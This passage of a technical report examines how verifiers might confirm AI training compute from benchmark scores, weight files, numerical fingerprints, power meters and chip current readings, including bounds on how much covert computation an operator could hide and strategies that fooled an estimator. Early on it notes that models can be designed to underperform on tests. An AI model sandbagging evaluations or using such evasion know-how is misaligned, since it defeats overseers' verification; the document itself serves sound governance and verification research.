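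Post-training is another confounder. Epoch AI doesn't apply its method to reasoning models such as o1, which excludes most of today's leading models, because their scores may relate to training compute differently. A verifier could ask for the base model, from before post-training, but its score would still depend heavily on the prompt. Putting example solutions written by DeepSeek's reasoning model in the prompt raised the 56-billion-parameter Nemotron-H base model's score on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, from 35.2% to 74.8%. According to Denain, scores on that benchmark rise by about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the new prompt would look like more than 200 times as much compute. The same change lowered the score of Llama 3.1 70B.

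These confounders mostly make an honest developer look as if it had under-reported its compute. A dishonest developer has an incentive to make its model look less capable, and Erben and colleagues point out that developers can design models to underperform on tests. A low score is therefore weak evidence of low compute, especially since badly run training can use a lot of compute and still produce a mediocre model.

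### Parameters and tokens from the weight file

A weight file stores the parameters as tensors, which are arrays of numbers, and lists the dimensions of each one. Multiplying each tensor's dimensions together and adding the results gives the exact number of parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, the verifier also needs to know how many experts process each token, which the model's configuration file normally lists.

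When the token count is public, a model's parameter count can be enough to show whether its training compute crossed a threshold. The developer of GLM-4, a Chinese model, disclosed 10 trillion training tokens but not the number of parameters. Epoch AI used an outside guess of 200 billion parameters and estimated 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, give or take a factor of 10. With 10 trillion tokens, a model crosses the EU threshold at 167 billion parameters, so the weights would show whether GLM-4 crossed it.

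A model's dimensions don't depend on the number of training tokens. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) released several models with the same 2-billion-parameter architecture but different amounts of training, including one trained on 919 billion tokens and another on 1.4 trillion. Their training compute differs by a factor of 1.5, but a verifier who added up the tensor sizes would get the same total for both.

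One proposal would get the token count from the values of the weights instead. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports what happened to more than 1,500 checkpoints of Pythia, an open family of models, after quantisation (conversion to fewer bits). The loss rose more for checkpoints with more training, and the increase fitted

$$\Delta L = 0.017 \times \frac{D^{0.5251}}{N^{0.2261} \times P^{5.4967}}$$

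where P is the number of bits after conversion. A verifier could quantise a model, measure the increase in loss and solve for D. The explanation offered is that weights barely change late in training, so rounding can push them further than recent training steps did.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, found that the learning rate explains most of this effect. When SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model, was trained, the damage from quantisation stayed roughly constant for about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate. The researchers also trained versions of a 160-million-parameter model on between about 10 billion and 100 billion tokens. After the learning rate fell, all the versions had similar quantisation errors, whereas the formula predicts that ten times as many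 tokens would multiply the error by 3.4. Averaging several checkpoints also reduced the error. I therefore wouldn't use quantisation error to check a declared token count.

### What the stored format shows

The format of the weight file does not reliably indicate the training format. Puro-2B's main matrix multiplications ran in FP8, but its master weights and optimiser state stayed in BF16 or FP32, so a file saved from the master weights would be in BF16 or FP32. The larger Nemotron-H model also trained mostly in FP8, with only the first four and last four layers in BF16, yet NVIDIA could evaluate it in BF16.

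A low-precision file can also come from a higher-precision training run. For example, the public 2-bit, 3-bit and 4-bit Pythia checkpoints were all quantised from 16-bit weights. If every weight in a BF16 file were a value that FP8 can represent, a verifier could tell that someone had rounded the weights, but not whether this happened during training or afterwards.

The model's behaviour might offer better clues. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar and colleagues found that models trained in lower precision degrade less when quantised later, because low-precision training makes their weights robust to rounding errors. The loss of effective parameters described above has the opposite effect, but a smaller one. A small loss from quantisation could therefore point to low-precision training, but given what Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found, it could also point to a high final learning rate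 or averaged checkpoints.

The format a model works best in is another possible clue to its training. The 56-billion-parameter Nemotron-H eventually scored higher when NVIDIA ran it in FP8, its main training format, than in BF16. But NVIDIA's other FP8-trained models usually did slightly better in BF16, so this test would have given the wrong answer for most of them.

### Numerical fingerprints

Chips and software leave traces in the outputs of the models they run. Suppose a machine rounds to a whole number after every addition. Adding 0.4 to 100.4 gives 101, and adding 0.5 to that gives 102. Adding 0.4 and 0.5 together first gives 1, and adding that to 100.4 gives 101. Real chips round much more finely, but different chips add numbers in different orders, so the same model gives slightly different outputs on different machines.

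*Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme, 2021) used such differences to identify the hardware and software that had produced a model's predictions. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to large language models. The researchers asked a model for random words and collected its logits, the raw scores from which it calculates the probability of each possible next token. They trained a classifier to recognise patterns in the bits of these numbers.

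| Test | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Known model, four number formats | over 99.5% | 25% |
| Known model, 18 combinations of chip, format and software | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| Known model, 16 combinations on cloud servers | 99.1% | 6.3% |
| Unknown model, four number formats | 22.7% to 60.3% | 25% |

For a known model, the classifier can learn from copies running on each candidate machine. It works much worse on a model it hasn't seen. Some chips are too similar to tell apart, and changing the number of requests processed together changes the fingerprint.

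The logits are important for identifying a model's number format. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to identify the format from text alone. A 16-bit model was trained to judge the outputs of its quantised versions, but it failed to identify the number of bits when it was given one text at a time.

All these methods identify the setup that runs a model, not the one that trained it. If a verifier runs the finished weights on its own chips, the rounding pattern in the logits comes from those chips. Any traces of the training setup would have to be in the weights, mixed with the effects of the data, batch order and random starting values. The verifier would also need comparison models trained on each candidate setup, which are far more expensive than extra copies of one model.

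The closest study, *Classifying the classifier* (2020), used about 16,000 training runs with varied settings to test what the weights of small image-recognition networks reveal about how they were trained. The networks had at most about 390,000 weights. Puro-2B's best run cost about $6,900, which is cheap for a language model, but a thousand such runs would cost about $6.9 million. Building a comparable dataset of frontier models isn't realistic.

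### Checkpoints and optimiser state

Luo and colleagues note that developers who publish weights usually withhold the exact training data, its order and the complete training state. A verifier with the power to demand documents could ask for these, along with intermediate checkpoints.

A series of checkpoints shows how the run progressed. If a developer declares one checkpoint per 100 billion tokens, the loss should fall smoothly from one to the next and respond when the learning rate drops. The weights should also change less towards the end. A missing stretch of training could show up as an unusually large jump between checkpoints. Early checkpoints are particularly useful if the developer switched formats, because a final stretch in BF16 can remove some signs of earlier FP4 training.

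The optimiser state typically contains a step counter and running averages of recent gradients. Multiplying the number of steps by the tokens per step gives the total number of training tokens. For Puro-2B, each step used 1,536 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 6.3 million tokens, so training on 1.4 trillion tokens should take about 222,000 steps. The developer can change the counter as easily as any other number in the file, so this is mainly a consistency check.

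The gradient averages might also show traces of the number format used in training. NVIDIA suspects that FP8 rounds very small gradients to zero late in training, as NVFP4 seems to do. An unusually large number of averages at or near zero would therefore be consistent with low-precision training, but nobody seems to have tested whether this can identify the format.

Training logs can contain similar traces. *OPEN-1B* (2026) compares an INT8 run with a BF16 run that used the same architecture, recipe and order of data. The two runs' ordinary losses slowly diverged, and their z-losses, a term that keeps the logits from growing too large, differed much more. But the runs used different training software, so the number format may not explain the whole difference. A verifier with the curves from only one run would also have nothing to compare them with, unless it re-ran part of the training from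 a checkpoint, using the optimiser state and the data.

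## How much computation can a power meter confirm or rule out?

When a chip does familiar work in a known number format, a verifier can estimate the number of operations from its power draw to within about 10%. The method is much weaker against an operator that wants to hide computation. Measurements on A100s can't rule out undeclared work that exceeds the most the chip could have done in FP16 over the same period. Even that result assumes that the verifier has confirmed the declared work and its format by other means.

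### Measuring a cooperative training run

Every operation uses energy, so dividing a run's energy by the energy per operation should give the number of operations. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher tested this on two V100s, an older NVIDIA chip, by training small language models in 88 configurations with different settings, such as width, depth, text length and batch size. All of them used FP16 and kept both chips busy at least 80% of the time. A software tool calculated the true number of operations from the matrix sizes.

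The simplest estimator was

$$C \approx \frac{E - P_{\text{extra}} \times t}{e}$$

where C is the number of operations, E the energy used above the idle level and t the length of the run. The other two terms are constants: e is the energy per operation, and P_extra is power that doesn't depend on the amount of computation. A longer version also subtracted energy for memory traffic and for traffic between the two chips. The researcher fitted the constants on two-thirds of the configurations and tested them on the rest, with 200 random splits.

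| Estimator | Inputs | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | power, memory traffic, traffic between chips | 15.1% |
| Linear | power, memory traffic | 15.1% |
| Linear | power | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | all three, plus duration | 10.4% |

In the linear model, power alone did better than power combined with the traffic readings. This helps a verifier because a power meter is easier to install than a tap on the links between chips. In an earlier test on a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer that draws at most 25 watts, the mean error was 4.5% across 21 configurations, all in FP32.

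Errors of this size are well within the 30% margin that the European Commission allows developers. But when the researcher ran workloads designed to mislead the V100 estimator, the median error rose to about 25% under the strongest strategy, and in the worst configuration the estimate was 41% too low. With that error, a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be estimated at 9.4 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. The same person built the estimator and tried to fool it, so a determined operator might find a strategy that produces larger errors.

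Both estimators also need the energy per operation to stay the same between calibration and the run being checked. Neither experiment tested what happens when the number format changes.

### Why one energy reading fits many workloads

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computation an operator could hide if it controlled everything except the meter. They assume a meter on the power feed, because the chip's own readings pass through hardware and software that the operator controls. Their starting point is

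$$P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t)$$

where P is the power draw at time t, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the overhead, meaning power that the machine draws whether or not it computes.

The meter measures only power. Suppose a chip used 20 megajoules in a day on top of its overhead. That could be 10^19 operations at 2 picojoules (pJ, 10^−12 joules) each, or 2 × 10^19 at 1 pJ each. The verifier can't tell which without knowing the energy per operation.

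The energy per operation depends on how much circuitry switches between 0 and 1:

$$r = \alpha \times \frac{C_{\text{circuit}}}{N} \times V^2$$

Here α is the share of the circuitry that switches in each clock cycle, C_circuit is the circuitry's total capacitance, N is the number of operations per cycle and V is the supply voltage. At a fixed voltage, a faster clock performs more operations per second but each uses the same energy, so clock speed isn't in the formula. It matters indirectly, because chips raise the voltage to run faster.

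Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects on an A100 by multiplying 2,048 × 2,048 matrices in 60 combinations of format, data and memory use. They held two factors fixed to isolate the third.

| Factor | Range | Change in energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | INT8 to FP32 | 13.5 times |
| Data values | all zeros to a pattern that flips every bit | 1.88 times |
| Memory locality | data reused on the chip or fetched from main memory | 1.04 times |
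| Voltage | not varied in the experiment | about 1.5 times (assumed) |

The small effect of memory locality fits the V100 result, where accounting for memory traffic didn't improve the estimate. The effect would probably be larger for workloads limited mainly by memory speed.

The factor of 13.5 overstates the difference in energy per operation between the formats developers choose from. Most of it comes from FP32, which the A100 runs on its ordinary cores instead of its Tensor Cores. With all-zero data, FP16 took 1.10 pJ per operation and INT8 took 0.786 pJ, a ratio of only 1.4. An estimator calibrated on FP16 would therefore undercount the operations in an INT8 run by almost 30%.

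Data values affect energy more than the choice between FP16 and INT8 does. FP16 operations ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. If data values change the energy of INT8 operations by the same factor of 1.88, INT8 ranges from about 0.79 to 1.48 pJ, which overlaps with FP16. Even a verifier who knew the exact number of operations often couldn't tell from the energy which format was used.

A meter can still rule out very large runs. At the measured rates, 10^25 operations on A100s need between 3.1 and 6.1 gigawatt-hours in FP16, and at least 2.2 in INT8. If the A100s at a site used only 1 gigawatt-hour in total, their operator can't plausibly have trained a model above the EU threshold on them. If they used 4 gigawatt-hours, such a run is possible but not confirmed, because other work could have used the same energy.

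### The energy limit and the capacity limit

An operator that does more work than it declares is harder to check. Kimpson and colleagues derive a limit on the undeclared work, but they assume that the declared work ran, which a power meter can't confirm.

Suppose the operator declares C_dec operations over a period of length T. If C_cov is the number of undeclared operations, the total energy is

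$$E = r_{\text{dec}}\,C_{\text{dec}} + r_{\text{cov}}\,C_{\text{cov}} + E_0$$

where r_dec and r_cov are the average energies of a declared and an undeclared operation, and E₀ is the overhead energy.

The verifier knows r_dec only to within a range, from r_lo to r_hi, and knows E₀ only to within a range of width ΔE₀. Undeclared work always adds energy, so only a high reading is suspicious. To avoid accusing an honest operator, the verifier has to accept any reading up to the most that the declared work could have used, with r_dec at r_hi and the overhead at its maximum. If the declared work was in fact cheap and the overhead low, the difference could have powered undeclared work:

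$$C_{\text{cov}} \le \frac{(r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}})\,C_{\text{dec}} + \Delta E_0}{r_{\text{cov}}}$$

It helps to express this as a fraction of what the machine could do. Let F_max be the chip's peak rate in the declared format, so that C_max = F_max × T is the most it could compute in that format. Let h = C_dec / C_max be the declared utilisation. Dividing by C_max gives the energy limit:

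$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}}{C_{\text{max}}} \le s\,h + b, \qquad s = \frac{r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{cov}}}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta P_0}{r_{\text{cov}}\,F_{\text{max}}}$$

where ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead power, or ΔE₀ / T. The term s reflects uncertainty about the declared work, and b reflects uncertainty about the overhead. For r_cov, the verifier has to assume the cheapest undeclared operation possible.

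Undeclared work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. If γ is the peak rate of the undeclared format divided by the peak rate of the declared one, the capacity limit is

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}}{C_{\text{max}}} \le (1 - h)\,\gamma$$

The covert-compute bound, β, is whichever limit is lower. More declared work raises the energy limit, because it brings more uncertainty about energy, but lowers the capacity limit, because it leaves less time. The worst case for the verifier is where the two are equal:

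$$s\,h^* + b = (1 - h^*)\,\gamma \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h^* = \frac{\gamma - b}{s + \gamma}, \qquad \beta^* = \gamma\,\frac{s + b}{s + \gamma}$$

The formula holds as long as b is smaller than γ. β is the ratio of undeclared operations to the machine's capacity in the declared format, so it can exceed 1 if the undeclared work runs in a faster format.

### The result for an A100

The main calculation has declared work in FP16 and undeclared work in INT8, which is twice as fast on an A100.

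| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r_lo to r_hi | energy of a declared FP16 operation | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ |
| r_cov | energy of an undeclared INT8 operation | 0.51 pJ |
| ΔP₀ | uncertainty in the overhead | 41.2 W |
| F_max | peak FP16 rate | 312 × 10^12 per second |
| γ | INT8 peak divided by FP16 peak | 2 |

The 0.51 pJ figure is lower than the 0.786 pJ given above because it includes only the extra energy of adding an INT8 operation, while the 0.786 pJ also includes a share of the energy the chip would have used anyway. To measure the extra energy, Kimpson and colleagues ran the same FP16 work in a series of ten-second windows, added varying amounts of INT8 work on zeros, and measured how much the energy rose per added operation. Their estimate was 0.53 pJ, and 0.51 pJ is the lower end of its confidence range.

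For the overhead, they took 25 readings of an A100 that wasn't running any declared work. The lowest was 62.9 watts, from a cold chip, and the highest was 96.2 watts, just after heavy work. Allowing 5% for meter error widens the range to between 59.8 and 101.0 watts. The inputs then give

$$s = \frac{2.19 - 1.10}{0.51} \approx 2.14, \qquad b = \frac{41.2}{0.51 \times 10^{-12} \times 312 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.26$$

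$$\beta^* = 2 \times \frac{2.14 + 0.26}{2.14 + 2} \approx 1.16, \qquad h^* \approx 0.42$$

Over one day, an A100 could perform at most 2.7 × 10^19 FP16 operations. If the operator declares 42% of that, the declared work could have used from 12.5 to 24.9 megajoules, a range of 12.4 megajoules. Uncertainty about overhead adds another 3.6 megajoules. The combined 16 megajoules is enough energy for 3.1 × 10^19 INT8 operations, or 1.16 times the chip's FP16 capacity for the day. The remaining 58% of the day is also just long enough to run them.

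An honest training run normally has a utilisation of 20% to 60%, which is close to the worst case. The bound is 0.69 at 20% utilisation and 0.80 at 60%. It falls to zero only when the declared work uses all of the machine's capacity, which never happens in real training.

To see what this means for a threshold, suppose the result for one chip applies to each of 8,000 A100s running for 30 days. At 42% utilisation, the operator would declare 2.7 × 10^24 operations. The meter couldn't rule out another 7.5 × 10^24, which would bring the total to just above 10^25.

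These figures assume that the verifier has confirmed that the declared work ran in FP16. Without that check, the operator could have run the declared work in INT8 too, at as little as 0.786 pJ per operation and in half the time. The same two limits then give a bound of roughly 1.5. A power meter is therefore a poor starting point for checking precision, because it works best when another method has already established the format.

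The 1.16 is an upper bound. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the undeclared work all use their minimum resources at the same time, which might not be achievable on a real chip. It also uses published peak rates, which overstate the operator's capacity. Kimpson and colleagues measured INT8 as only 1.25 times as fast as FP16, and with their measured speeds the bound was 0.91.

They also tested how much undeclared work an operator could hide in practice. On another A100, undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the chip's FP16 capacity passed the energy test. The declared utilisation in that test was 21.6%, and the formula allows up to 0.72 at that level. The true worst case for this kind of chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is too much for a verifier who needs to know whether a run crossed a threshold by a factor of less than 2.

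### What further checks buy

Other checks and assumptions reduce the bound by narrowing one of its inputs. Each of the first four rows of the table keeps the checks and assumptions from the rows above it. The last two rows cover a separate case, in which the verifier knows that any undeclared work ran in FP16.

| What the verifier adds | β* | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the declared format | 1.16 | the declared work ran, in FP16 |
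| Re-execution of the declared work | 0.34 | the original chip's clock is known, and energy per operation matches to within 0.05 pJ |
| Limit on the type of undeclared work | 0.071 | it costs at least as much as two measured transformer workloads |
| Narrower overhead range | 0.059 | the chip was active throughout |
| FP16 undeclared work, with the format check only | 0.66 | nobody used a faster or cheaper format |
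| FP16 undeclared work, with re-execution | 0.23 | the same, and a known clock |

**Re-execution.** If the verifier reruns the declared work on its own chips, as a later section describes, it can measure the energy that work uses instead of allowing for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. Some uncertainty remains because no two machines use exactly the same energy. Kimpson and colleagues found differences of 2% to 3% between A100s of the same model and assumed a gap of 0.05 pJ, which gives a bound of 0.34. With a gap of 0.2 pJ, which they suggest for chips from different vendors, the bound would be about 0.54.

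Re-execution only works if the verifier knows the clock speed of the original run, since the clock determines the voltage. Modern chips can vary their voltage by roughly 10% in either direction, and energy depends on voltage squared, so the energy per operation can vary by a factor of (1.1 / 0.9)² ≈ 1.5. An operation that uses 2.19 pJ in the verifier's run might have used only 1.46 pJ in the operator's. With these values as r_hi and r_lo, the bound is about 1, so re-execution achieves very little if the clock speed is unknown.

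No verifier can reliably observe the chip's clock speed today. Kimpson and colleagues list three possible routes: signed clock readings from the chip, a site policy that locks the clocks, or an antenna near the rack that picks up the chip's electromagnetic emissions. They consider none of these deployable yet, so the 0.34 and all results that depend on it describe what a future verification system might achieve. Only the 1.16 and 0.66 in the table can be used without knowing the clock speed, but the measurements behind them don't cover the full range of clock speeds either.

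The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes almost entirely from assuming a different type of undeclared work, which raises the energy per undeclared operation from 0.51 pJ to 2.53 pJ. The lower figure is for multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. For the higher figure, Kimpson and colleagues converted a layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, to INT8 and ran it on real text. They tested two versions, and 2.53 pJ is the lower end of the results.

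This is an assumption about what the operator is hiding, and no meter can check it. The value may also be too high. It exceeds the 2.19 pJ of the most energy-intensive FP16 multiplication, although most developers would use INT8 partly to save energy. The attention calculations in the layer stayed in FP16, and some of the energy probably went into moving and converting data, an overhead that better software could reduce. Kimpson and colleagues say the figure isn't a minimum for all useful computation.

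A working chip can't draw as little overhead power as a cold one. Excluding the cold readings narrows the uncertainty in the overhead from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and lowers the bound from 0.071 to 0.059. This is the most reasonable of the assumptions, but applied by itself, straight after the format check, it lowers the bound only from 1.16 to 1.12. By the last step, about 70% of the remaining bound comes from the overhead, and a trusted direct measurement of the overhead would lower the bound to 0.030.

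### Would hidden training use FP16?

The 0.66 figure holds only if the verifier knows that any undeclared work ran in FP16. Kimpson and colleagues consider that a reasonable assumption if the operator is secretly training a frontier model, because in their view INT8 pre-training "is not a viable route to the capability an adversary wants".

Recent experiments make that less certain. In *INT v.s. FP*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters in a block-scaled version of INT8 and reported almost no loss in accuracy compared with BF16. They had to exclude the value −128, which has no positive counterpart in INT8 and biased the gradients. The INT8 model in *OPEN-1B*, whose loss drifted away from BF16's as described above, had 1.6 billion parameters.

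Both are tiny by frontier standards, so Kimpson and colleagues could still be right about large models. But small FP8 and FP4 runs also came before the large ones, so a bound that only holds if nobody makes INT8 work at scale is fragile. The operator might also be generating synthetic data with a finished model instead of training. This work runs well in INT8 and can count towards the training total.

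On newer chips, INT8 hardly matters, because FP8 and FP4 have replaced it as the fast formats. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026) lists the peak rates of NVIDIA's B300 as 4,500 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 2,250 in FP16, but only 150 TOPS in INT8. An operator hiding a training run on B300s would therefore have good reason to choose FP8 over INT8. As described above, NVIDIA and DeepSeek have pre-trained large models in FP4 and FP8 with little or no visible loss of accuracy. A verifier therefore can't safely assume that hidden training on these chips would use a 16-bit format, and shouldn't rely on the 0.66 or the 0.23.

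Faster formats also increase γ. The step from FP16 to FP8 still gives a γ of 2 on a B300. FP4 can double the speed again, as it does on the Blackwell workstation card tested in *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026). The gaps are wider still on Rubin. No one has published the other inputs for these chips, but putting Rubin's values of γ into the formula with the A100's s and b shows how much speed alone could matter:

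| Declared and undeclared formats | γ | β* with the A100's s and b |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 and INT8 on an A100 | 2 | 1.16 |
| BF16 and FP8 on Rubin | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| BF16 and FP4 on Rubin | 8.75 | 1.9 |

For fixed s and b, the bound can't exceed s + b, or about 2.4 with these inputs, however fast the undeclared format is, because the unexplained energy limits how much undeclared work is possible. But s and b also depend on the format. Both have the energy of an undeclared operation in the denominator, so a format that uses less energy per operation makes them larger.

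FP4 operations probably use less energy than FP8 operations. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports about 17 watts for FP4 and 46 watts for FP8 on a consumer graphics card. These are power readings during small tests, not energies per operation, so they can't go straight into the formula. But if FP4 was at least as fast as FP8 in those tests, each FP4 operation used well under half the energy of an FP8 operation.

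### From one A100 to a data centre

All the measurements behind the bound come from one GPU model in one cluster. The formula applies to any chip, but the measured energies don't. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) found that NVIDIA's B200 was 32% more energy-efficient in training than its predecessor, the H200. A verifier would need new measurements for every chip model, and independent ones are only starting to appear for the latest generation. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, published in October 2026, reports no known earlier independent comparison of the B200 and B300 across both AI and scientific workloads.

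Format still strongly affects energy use in the newer chips. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) compares two ways of multiplying FP32 matrices on a GB200. One uses the chip's FP32 units, and the other builds each FP32 multiplication out of nine BF16 ones. For larger matrices, the BF16 version was about 40% more energy-efficient, even though it used far more operations.

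That example also shows that a verifier needs to specify which operations it is counting. Kimpson and colleagues count everything the chip executes, since all of it uses energy. The Commission's rules leave out recomputation, so an honest developer may perform up to a third more operations than it declares. The verifier would have to allow for the extra energy.

The energy readings came from a counter built into the A100, not from the external meter the method calls for. NVIDIA doesn't publish an accuracy figure for that counter, so Kimpson and colleagues used the 5% figure it gives for power readings on much older chips. The counter was good enough for a laboratory measurement on a chip they trusted, but a real verifier couldn't use it because the operator controls the chip.

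A meter on the site's power feed also measures everything else in the building. By Epoch AI's power formula above, a site draws another 676 watts for each 700-watt H100. If the verifier knew that extra power only to within 10%, this would add 68 watts of uncertainty in each direction. The total uncertainty about the overhead in the A100 calculation was only 41.2 watts.

Rated power isn't an adequate substitute for measured power. Researchers who metered a server with eight H100s during training recorded a maximum of about 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kilowatts, even though the chips were almost fully busy.

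There is also no bound yet for a whole facility. The example of 8,000 A100s above multiplied the result for one chip, but an operator can give different chips different amounts of declared work, in different formats. Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to calculate the worst case over all these choices.

A meter could be more useful than the formula alone, which uses only total energy and allows power to change in any way from one moment to the next. Real chips can only change their power draw so quickly, and an operator that had committed to a schedule in advance would have to match it minute by minute. The pattern over time may also help distinguish training from other work, but it hasn't yet produced a tighter limit on the number of operations.

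## Can outside measurements show what kind of work a chip is doing?

Power or current readings over time can show whether a chip is training a model. On single chips and small servers, detectors have separated training from other work with about 97% or 98% accuracy. A verifier could use these readings to confirm that a declared run took place and how long it lasted. No published study appears to have identified a training run's number format from them.

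### Why training has a rhythm

A training run repeats the step described earlier many thousands of times. The matrix multiplications in the forward and backward passes draw a lot of power. If the run uses several chips, they exchange gradients so that all of them apply the same update, and their arithmetic units do little while the data travels. The optimiser's update then involves little arithmetic but reads and writes a lot of memory, so power draw dips.

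On a large cluster, each training cycle takes about a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model of this cycle based on published measurements. In that model, the forward and backward passes fill 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% while the chips exchange gradients.

Inference, which means running a finished model, has no backward pass or optimiser update. During prefill, a server processes each prompt in a burst of matrix multiplication. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed. Requests arrive irregularly and the server keeps changing which ones it processes together, so its power usually fluctuates without a fixed cycle.

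A detector needs this pattern over time because a snapshot can be misleading. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 286 non-training configurations, mostly inference, on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range for training.

### Classifiers and signature checks

A verifier can look for training in two ways. It can collect labelled examples of training, inference and other work on its own chips, fit a classifier to them, and apply the classifier to the operator's chips. Or it can record the declared work on the operator's chips and flag anything that looks different from that recording. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, calls the second method a signature check.

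A classifier and a signature check raise alarms for different reasons. Suppose an operator declares that a chip is serving a chatbot, but it is running a physics simulation. A good classifier raises no alarm because the simulation isn't training, but a signature check does because nobody declared the simulation. In Kimpson's tests, undeclared non-AI work kept the signature check in alarm 99.8% of the time, while a classifier raised no alarm. The signature check also flagged a training run that discarded every update, so an alarm gives the verifier a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that anyone trained a model.

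### How well do classifiers work?

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA chips report about themselves, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, sampled once per second. They collected about 117 GPU-hours of data from 1,404 runs on nine GPU types, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. When they left one GPU type out of the fitting data and tested on it, accuracy was above 99%. These results assume that the operator can't falsify the readings, a problem discussed in a later section.

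An external probe avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of an H200 and measured the current about 10 million times per second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 25 non-AI workloads and 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. On models it hadn't seen, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples per second, so a much slower probe could be used.

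However, classifiers can fail when the workloads change. Kimpson fitted two classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and applied them to new recordings from an H200. One labelled every window of ordinary prefill as training. The other made that mistake in 2.4% of windows, but it completely missed one hidden training run. A classifier that works on a new chip may therefore still fail on a new kind of inference, and the verifier wouldn't know in advance which error to expect.

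### A signature check on one H200

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 with a similar probe. All the AI work used a language model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson trained the detector only on declared work, which was prefill, decode and idling. The detector scored how unusual each five-second window was compared with that work, and flagged windows that scored above a threshold Kimpson had set using separate recordings.

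The check flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained prohibited training. When run continuously, it raised an alarm whenever it had flagged three of the last five windows. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, in declared inference, and the check detected all of them. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on.

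The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. Inference caused no alarms, but it ran for only 28 minutes, which is too short to rule out a true rate of up to about 6 alarms per hour.

The detector also barely separated declared from undeclared work. Declared work scored from 0.39 to 0.68, while training and other undeclared work scored from 0.66 to 0.71, so the ranges overlapped slightly. The overlap could easily be larger on a busier server with several models and varying demand.

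### Why the reference recording must be honest

The recordings of declared work, called the reference, determine what counts as normal for the detector. The verifier has to make them on the operator's chips, where the operator controls what runs. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the detector can end up classifying training as declared work.

Some faulty references are easy to notice. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which Kimpson calls a loud failure. If the reference includes training, the failure can be silent. The monitor then misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work, so it looks like a working monitor.

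A verifier can test whether a monitor has silently failed by running known training on the chip. A working monitor flagged all of this training, while one that had silently failed flagged 0.17%. Another faulty monitor flagged over 99% of ordinary training but missed a hidden run, so passing this test isn't enough to show that a monitor works.

The verifier therefore has to make sure that the operator isn't training during the recording, which is almost the same problem that the signature check is meant to solve. Kimpson likens this to nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors compare warheads with a template and must first confirm that the template is genuine. The verifier could supply the software for the recording or screen the recording with a classifier, although the classifier that mistook prefill for training would also reject honest recordings.

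Even an honest reference has to cover more than one session, because references made from about four minutes of decode on a single day flagged 29% of decode windows from other days.

### Reading the power of a whole data centre

A meter on a building's power supply is easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues tested whether such a meter could detect the rhythm of training, but only in simulation. They built the inference part of the simulation themselves and haven't compared it with real measurements. Their real measurements come from a single A100 and mainly show how much evasion slows training.

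Their detector divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then looks for a strong frequency, allowing it to wander slowly from frame to frame because overheating, network congestion or one slow chip can change the length of a training step. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of steady runs, but only 59% when the frequency typically wandered by 0.1 cycles per second. The new detector caught at least 96% of runs at every level of wandering, with false alarms in 1% of recordings.

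The meter has to take at least two readings per second, or about 3.4 if it filters out faster changes before sampling. Each reading can average power over at most half a second. With one-second averages, detection dropped to 32%. If a training step takes exactly one second, each average covers one complete cycle and all the readings are the same. A meter that only reports total energy couldn't detect this rhythm, though it could support the calculations in the previous section.

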